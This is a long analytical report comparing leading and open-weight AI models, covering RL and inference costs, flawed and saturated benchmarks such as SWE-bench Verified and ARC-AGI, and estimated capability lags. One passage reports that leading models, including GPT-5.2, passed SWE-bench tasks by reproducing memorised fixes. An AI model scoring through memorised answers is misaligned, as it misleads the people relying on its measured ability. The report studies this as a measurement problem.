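A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He concludes that further progress from RL will depend on increasingly long and expensive answers.

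The estimate comes mainly from two graphs that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the graphs have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in reading the graphs. Taken literally, these scores imply a factor of about 4,000, while Ord's 10,000 comes from treating the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope. Better RL recipes would reduce the factor further. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues developed improved more than twice as steeply as an older method.

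*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines what agents cost per task, using a METR graph of several models' 50% time horizons against spending. As spending increases, the horizons rise quickly at first, then slowly, and then hardly at all. By comparison, a human engineer at $120 an hour costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task.

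Ord found each model's lowest cost per hour of human work replaced, which ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially, which would make the longest tasks that models can do too expensive for most users at first.

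Ord warns that METR estimated the OpenAI costs from the prices of an older model, so the true figures could be several times lower. His method probably also overstates them, because he divides the graph's spending limit per task by the 50% horizon. That horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. The plateaus are more reliable evidence than the dollar figures. They mean that a follower whose model levels off at one hour can't reach a four-hour horizon by letting it run for longer.

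When a follower's model can do a task, the cost of doing it falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, the same range as in *The Price of Progress*. At that rate, a user with a tenth of the leader's budget per task can afford the same performance after 12 to 17 months. The decline may be slower outside benchmarks, since small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other uses.

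### Better recipes and moving limits

Fogelson and colleagues proved that developers converge on bounded measures, but their proof requires both developers to be on the same curve, and in RL they may not be. If only the leader finds the precision fix, the leader approaches 61% and the follower approaches 52%, however much compute the follower adds. The follower could instead be the one to find the fix, and would then overtake the leader despite having less compute.

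Some improvements are worthwhile only for developers with a lot of compute. Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 30% with a B of 1.7. The first has a limit of 55% and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second uses longer answers and bigger batches, has a limit of 65%, and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. With 1,000 GPU-hours, the first reaches 43% and the second 33%. With 10,000, the first reaches 55% and the second 59%. A follower with the smaller budget does better with the first recipe, but that recipe limits it to 55%, while a leader with enough compute for the second can approach 65%.

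The precision fix, by contrast, costs little once a developer knows about it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that spends far less on compute than the leaders, identified the mismatch and published the remedy. Khatri and colleagues also took their loss function from MiniMax. For improvements of this kind, the length of a lead depends far more on how soon other developers learn of them than on the compute ratio.

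## When a benchmark saturates, has the ability reached a ceiling or only the test?

In the longest RL run by Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate levelled off at about 65%. The best commercial models more often level off close to 100%, where it is hard to tell whether they have mastered the ability or the test no longer has questions that separate good models from better ones. Followers who reach the same score have caught up in the first case, but in the second the leader may be as far ahead as before.

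### Why scores follow an S-curve

As compute grows, test scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In 2024 Owen fitted S-curves relating the logarithm of compute to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Fogelson and colleagues explain the shape with their formula for accuracy, e^(−LT), where L is the reducible loss per token and T is the number of tokens in an answer.

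Under the Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute cuts L by 30%. When LT is 5, this raises the score only from 0.7% to 3%, because nearly every answer still contains a mistake. When LT is 1, it raises the score from 37% to 50%. When LT is 0.05, it raises the score only from 95.1% to 96.6%, because there were few mistakes left to remove.

On this curve, raising the score from 1% to 50% takes about five tenfold increases in compute, and raising it from 50% to 99% takes about twelve. A different exponent would change both numbers but not their ratio. Slow progress near the top is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped improving.

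### Faulty questions

Even a perfect model would often score below 100%. Suppose 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, and that the leader answers 99.9% of questions correctly and the follower 99%. If neither gets credit for the faulty questions, they score 94.9% and 94.1%. The follower makes ten times as many real mistakes but is marked wrong only 1.17 times as often. Questions with no defensible answer have the same effect. If a question has several reasonable answers and the grader accepts only one, even a perfect model has to guess which one.

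SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, had many such questions. It consists of 500 real software problems. For each one, the model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI staff organised the expert review that produced the set, but the company later stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the questions were responsible for the slow progress.

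OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 cases, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out, such as fixes for two further bugs. If nobody could solve any of the 82 from the description alone, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

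Models could exceed that limit by memorizing the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that apparently came from memorized release notes for the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in six months. A small score gap near the top of such a test may reflect differences in two developers' training data more than in their models' ability to program.

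OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it doesn't guarantee a gap between developers. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the graphs OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, which include FrontierCode 2.0. In most of them Anthropic's best scores were similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price.

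### Too few questions

Even a test without faults may not distinguish a model with 99% accuracy from one with 99.9%. On 100 questions, the first has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 90% chance, so they will often tie. The expected difference between their scores exceeds the usual margin of error only when the test has more than 500 questions.

How common this problem is depends on what counts as a tie. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but the second condition fails, they call it stagnated. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

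index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

An index of 1 means the five scores are identical, and an index of 0.7 or above counts as high saturation. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions.

This makes the index likely to treat scores as tied. On a test of 400 questions, a best score of 93% and a fifth-best score of 87.5% would count as highly saturated, although the ordinary formula puts them 2.6 standard errors apart. Akhtar and colleagues also tried using the full number of questions instead. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, so "nearly half" is a rough figure.

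The index also can't distinguish a test on which models have reached the highest achievable score from one on which they have all stalled below it. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% look as saturated as five tied at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that good estimates of a benchmark's true ceiling are rarely available. They have stronger evidence that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which is what one would expect if many ties come from imprecise measurement rather than mastery.

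### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI series is useful for studying this question because its makers tested the tasks on people. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first version, in which a solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in the second version without training. A perfect score is therefore possible, though few people would get one. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, one of the organisers put the average person's score at 66%.

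*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on the benchmark in May 2025. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Anyone watching only this test would have seen progress nearly stop in the second half of 2026.

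Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, give a very different impression of the same months. The benchmark puts a model into a simple game on a 64 by 64 grid without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many a person needs when first playing the game. The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

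Part of that rise came from the way models took the test. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted setup lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for the model that OpenAI released in September:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
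|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helps a lot in the standard setup but makes almost no difference in the adapted one, where the model scores near the maximum at every level of effort. So a test can be saturated for a model in one setup and still be informative about the same model in another. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from an adapted setup, and it scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz.

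Zeng and colleagues went further without changing the models. Their software has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%, although they reran the games that had gone badly at higher effort and kept the better score. Some of what ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show about models in the spring was therefore due to the software around them. Better software can't explain all of the improvement, though, since the best score on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

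### Do followers match leaders on the next test?

If a tie on an old test meant equal ability, the tied models should stay close on its replacement. ARC Prize's table has several models with scores on all three versions:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
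| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Inkling 2 Small, from an American start-up, ties with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first test and trails it by 2 points on the second and 70 on the third. DeepSeek's model trails GPT-6.2 by 4 points on the first test and 94 on the third.

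These gaps probably exaggerate the difference between the models. The table mixes standard and adapted results, and the setup alone can produce a large gap. In July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and were 2 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 led 30.2% to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI then tripled its model's score by changing two settings and, as The Decoder reported, said the model now beat Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons fair. The followers in the table might gain from similar changes. "Small" and "Flash" are also names for cheaper models, which may not be the best their developers can build. Still, GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% is more than ten times DeepSeek's 5.8%, so the setup is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

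A gap of 94 points can also correspond to a fairly short time lag. The leaders passed 5.8% sometime between late March and early July, so DeepSeek's October model was three to seven months behind on this test. That lag produced a large gap in scores because the leaders went up the steep part of the ARC-AGI-3 curve in one summer.

Small teams have done much better with systems built for the purpose. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a competition for open-source programs that run offline. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%, and the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 reached 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. This is the best evidence that followers can catch up quickly on a new test. But these teams had months to design a system around one kind of puzzle. A user who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar software or a new research problem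 can't count on that preparation.

### Telling a real ceiling from a spent test

The most direct check is to give the models harder questions of the same kind. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has harder puzzles, their scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so the weakest makes about 2.6 times as many errors as the strongest. The entries therefore differ in ability despite their tie on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 vary much more, but they are weaker evidence because that test adds exploration and planning over many moves. A model could be poor at those even if it had reached the ceiling on grid puzzles.

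If the models' remaining mistakes fall on different questions each time, they are occasional slips, and a longer test would measure how often they happen. If the models all fail the same questions, as ten identical scores suggest, someone has to examine those questions to find out whether they are faulty or merely hard, because the scores alone can't show this. Two people who took the original private set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task, so human scores just below 100% there came from slips and not from impossible tasks. If models had a real ceiling below 100%, they would keep failing sound questions that people can answer, however much compute and whatever training method their developers used.

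Sometimes a scoring rule discards information that the original records still contain. ARC-AGI-3 gives full marks for matching the human number of actions. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A successor that halved the number of actions again would score no better on those levels, but the action counts would show the improvement. Those counts do have a limit, since no player can finish a level in fewer moves than its shortest solution.

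When models keep improving in practical use after their scores flatten, that is another sign that only the test has reached its ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. A better model could gain at most 2 points on the test, but mathematics still had many harder problems on which it could show improvement.

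A lack of such gains is harder to interpret. Users may have no work hard enough to need the better model, which would be a practical ceiling in Pilz and colleagues' sense. Or a different weakness may limit how useful the model is. Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its scores, because it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. A follower with lower scores and better judgement could be more useful to many of those users, even though the leader's problem-solving ability was still improving.

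## How have the gaps between leaders and followers moved, and why?

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which have much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic but keep increasing their budgets. Since 2024 these followers have usually been two to ten months behind, depending on the test. The lag has grown and shrunk but never disappeared for long, and the leaders' best scores have kept rising.

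### Lags on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average (3.5 in the detailed results, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and that the average gap was 7 ECI points. By May 2026, its estimates were four months and 8 points. This small increase is only weak evidence that followers fell back, because Epoch calculated the two lags differently. The first calculation measured how much later open-weight models got to each score that both groups had reached. The second took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The first calculation leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached, while the second adds a day to the lag for every day without a better open-weight model.

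The May method is also lenient. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. That is closer to the roughly seven months the leaders take to gain 8 points, the size of the score gap.

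The averages conceal large swings. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the gap on the day a leading open-weight model came out was as follows:

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Best closed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 |
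| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 almost caught up with the leaders in the summer of 2024, but OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened the gap that September. The gap then grew for almost two years, until Kimi K3 halved it within a month. Most of the scores used to measure the gap are uncertain by two or three points, so only the larger differences mean much.

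Llama also helps explain why the average lag of open-weight models is shorter than the seven months Epoch AI reports for Chinese models since 2023. Llama is American, and its gap to the leaders in the summer of 2024 was the smallest of any open-weight model.

### Days behind at release

A simpler method is to find the first closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed since then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

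Raschka's method makes no allowance for noise, so a tiny difference in score can change the lag a lot. It puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. On the ECI, Llama beats GPT-4o by 0.2 points, and the first closed model ahead of it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama. Raschka's method puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. On the ECI, R1 beats o1-preview by 4 points and trails only the full o1, released 34 days before R1.

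His other figure for a leading Chinese model is 95 days, for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The sequence of 71, 130, 95 and 64 days has no clear trend.

### Catch-up times in three eras

The strongest case that the lag is shrinking comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent AI history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They argue that a single set of benchmarks can't cover all three, so they chose separate tests for each era and asked how long open-weight models took to match that era's first leading closed model.

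In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo had been out for almost 17 months when Llama 3.1 405B overtook it. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview in 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are very few for a trend, and the choice of starting model is partly a matter of judgement. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, the last catch-up time is 6 months. The leaders also sped up, from about 6 ECI points a year in the first era to 14 afterwards, so the three catch-up times correspond to roughly 8, 10 and 6 points of the leaders' progress (7 if the last era starts with GPT-5.2). Followers therefore didn't get closer in capability when the catch-up time first halved. This fits the time-lag formula, in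 which faster growth in effective compute shortens the lag even when the compute ratio is fixed. The second halving looks more like a real gain, because the gap in points shrank too.

Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the newest tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work. Their preference differs from the test results partly because Anthropic has built better products around Fable, and partly because developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

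### One model, seven lags

Several organisations tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026. Their differing results help show how much the choice of test matters.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and complete a whole attack. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, science, software and cyber. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results into an overall scale, much as the ECI does. The table also includes the agent benchmarks from SemiAnalysis, Zhipu AI's own comparison and the first closed model to score higher than GLM-5.2 on the ECI.

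| Measure | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI's own coding comparison | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| US government cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK government short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US government tests in all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |
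| UK government simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The developer's own comparison gives the shortest lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The individual results show how uneven the gap is:

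| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench (cyberattacks) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

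Followers training on public tests is unlikely to explain all of this, because GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. The mathematics and science tests are close to saturation and leave little room for a gap, while ExploitBench and PortBench are still hard for every model. CAISI's set includes only one private test, so its results can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of difficulty.

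A wider comparison of eight private and nine public benchmarks in 2026 found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. For most benchmarks, it recorded when a closed model first passed 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and how long an open-weight model took to pass the same mark. On both private and public benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

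The private tests may exaggerate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Still, a larger lag on private tests is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that its own index probably understates the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

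Task length matters too. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few simulated networks of this kind. It also can't tell whether the model lacked a particular cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If small differences in reliability accumulate, we would expect a larger gap on longer tasks.

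Cyber results also depend on the date. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. But by July, open-weight models had matched only closed models from February or earlier. They had not yet matched two closed models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps. Epoch AI's research overview, *Open-weight models*, puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It also reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

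### Convergence in human votes

On LM Arena, people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings have no maximum, but the models' scores have moved closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

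Part of this narrowing could happen without any follower catching up. As more models join a leaderboard, more of them land near the top, and the 10th-ranked model moves closer to the first. Raman and colleagues checked that the clustering near the top did not come only from a few developers releasing many models, and found that the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. New entrants could also account for some of that increase.

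The ratings may also depend on what voters ask. If most voters ask everyday questions that many models answer well, they will often have little reason to prefer the leader, even if it is much better at week-long programming projects. The ratings would then be approaching a practical ceiling, although the scale has no upper limit.

Developers also improved most where they were weakest. A developer's next model gained 4.8 points more in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, for every 10 points further the developer had trailed its best rival there. The relation was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases. It mostly reflects developers fixing their own weak categories, so it is only indirect evidence about the overall gap.

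Raman and colleagues prove that gaps close under certain conditions. In the simplest case, with one follower and one skill, the condition is that the follower's improvement in each period is at least a fixed share of its remaining gap. If that share is a half, the gap can never exceed twice the latest improvement, so it disappears if improvements shrink to zero. They do in the model, because extra investment adds less and less, and even a 100% win rate is worth a limited amount, which caps what a developer will invest in one period.

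On a logarithmic curve, a developer that spends the same amount every year improves more slowly over time, but one that multiplies its spending by the same factor every year keeps improving at the same rate. The proof doesn't apply to the second case, which is closer to how real budgets have behaved.

### Has the leader slowed down?

The leader's scores on the ECI are still rising steadily, whereas they should be levelling off if followers were catching up because capability had reached a ceiling. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models from September 2024 to June 2026. Extended to mid-September 2026, the line gives a score of about 165.8, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 166.

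The pace of progress is also about what logarithmic returns would produce. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic gains is tenfold, so effective compute grows about 50-fold. At roughly 9 points for each tenfold increase, that gives 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI observed. At the same growth rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be seven months behind, which is the average lag for Chinese models. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate for algorithms is so uncertain. Still, the main measurements are consistent with each other without assuming a ceiling.

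The gap varies across individual tests. Followers have practically caught up on school mathematics and GPQA Diamond but remain far behind on PortBench, so the same models show both regimes. The ECI stays informative because Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones saturate.

### Followers that stay small

The followers above are growing laboratories, but the Meek Models argument concerns a developer with a fixed budget. The closest available evidence comes from models small enough to run on a single consumer chip. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in ordinary use, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

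Google DeepMind's Gemma models have stayed at about 30 billion parameters for three generations. The scores from Epoch AI give this comparison with the leader on each release date:

| Model | Release | Score | Leader's score | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 130.0 | 8 points | 15 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | 142.7 | 12 points | 6 months |
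| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | 158.6 | 16 points | 15 months |

The gap in points doubled in less than two years, although the lag in months was the same at the end as at the beginning. Gemma isn't always the best small model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, also from April 2026, scored 145.0, about 14 points and 12 months behind.

The first two Gemma models are especially useful to compare because they took almost the same training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The score rose by 8.4 points from the first to the second, nearly all because of better methods and data, while the leaders gained 12.7 points. A follower with roughly constant training compute improved about two-thirds as fast as the leaders. That is slightly better than the 55% Fogelson and colleagues assumed in their time-horizon example, but small models are still falling behind on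 this scale.

Using Gemma to represent independent developers with small training budgets probably overstates how well they would do, because Google DeepMind is one of the leaders and can use its best methods and larger models to train its small ones. These results don't contradict convergence on prediction loss, which the ECI doesn't measure, but there is no sign yet that this convergence carries over to general capability.

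### How much does compute explain?

Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. If both had been trained equally efficiently, GPT-5 should have led by more than 9 points. It led by less than 2, so Kimi K2.5's training must have been about seven times as efficient.

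Some of that is the advantage of coming later. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, six months of progress accounts for a factor of about three, which leaves a factor of 2.4 unexplained. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, the unexplained factor is more than four. If they improve 60-fold a year, the upper end of MIRI's estimate, the delay accounts for all of it.

The compute figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI labels the figure for Kimi K2.5 "likely" and the one for GPT-5 only "speculative". If GPT-5 had used a third of the estimated amount, the expected gap would be about 5 points, and six months of tenfold yearly progress would more than cover the difference. The comparison shows that a follower can reach a leader's recent level with much less training compute, but not precisely how much less.

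The largest statistical study of the question is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which attributes 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Better methods matter much more further from the frontier. This fits the past two years fairly well. Moonshot and DeepSeek match earlier frontier models at low cost, but the developers with the most compute have usually set the new records.

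A lead in compute may be worth more than its ratio suggests, because some methods, like the transformer, improve efficiency more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured this effect in very small runs. At the rate it found, such a method would give a developer with ten times the compute a further advantage of about 2.6-fold, or nearly 4 ECI points. If such methods were common, the gap between leaders and followers with smaller runs should widen. The release-day gaps widened from 2024 to June 2026, but Kimi K3 then reversed half the increase.

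### Distillation

Followers can train their own models to imitate answers from a leader's model, a practice widely called distillation. They pay for the answers or collect them from users' conversations. They get some of the results of the leader's training without repeating all of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

Distillation doesn't require much text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, though not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, for example, beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method.

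A threefold saving in compute would add about 4 ECI points, almost half the gap that a tenfold compute ratio produces. It would also account for the part of Kimi K2.5's efficiency that six months of progress at tenfold per year doesn't explain, although that isn't evidence that Moonshot obtained it this way.

Distillation works less well for very small models. When DeepSeek trained models of different sizes on R1's answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, which may be another reason for the longer lags on private tests.

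Distillation also can't easily put a follower ahead, because it needs a better model to learn from. If a follower starts a three-month training run on the day the leader's model comes out, the leaders will on average have gained 3.5 more points by the time the run finishes. In practice, the follower also needs its own reinforcement learning to turn the leader's answers into reliable performance on long tasks.

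### Copied methods

Followers learn leaders' ideas from papers, conversations and researchers who change employers. Sometimes they only need to know that something works. After OpenAI announced o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

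DeepSeek's models illustrate how much a new method can improve performance. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 in December 2024 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2 a year later, an increase of only 27%. DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points, and the extra compute explains about one of them. The best closed score rose by 10 points over the same period, so DeepSeek narrowed the gap by 3 points.

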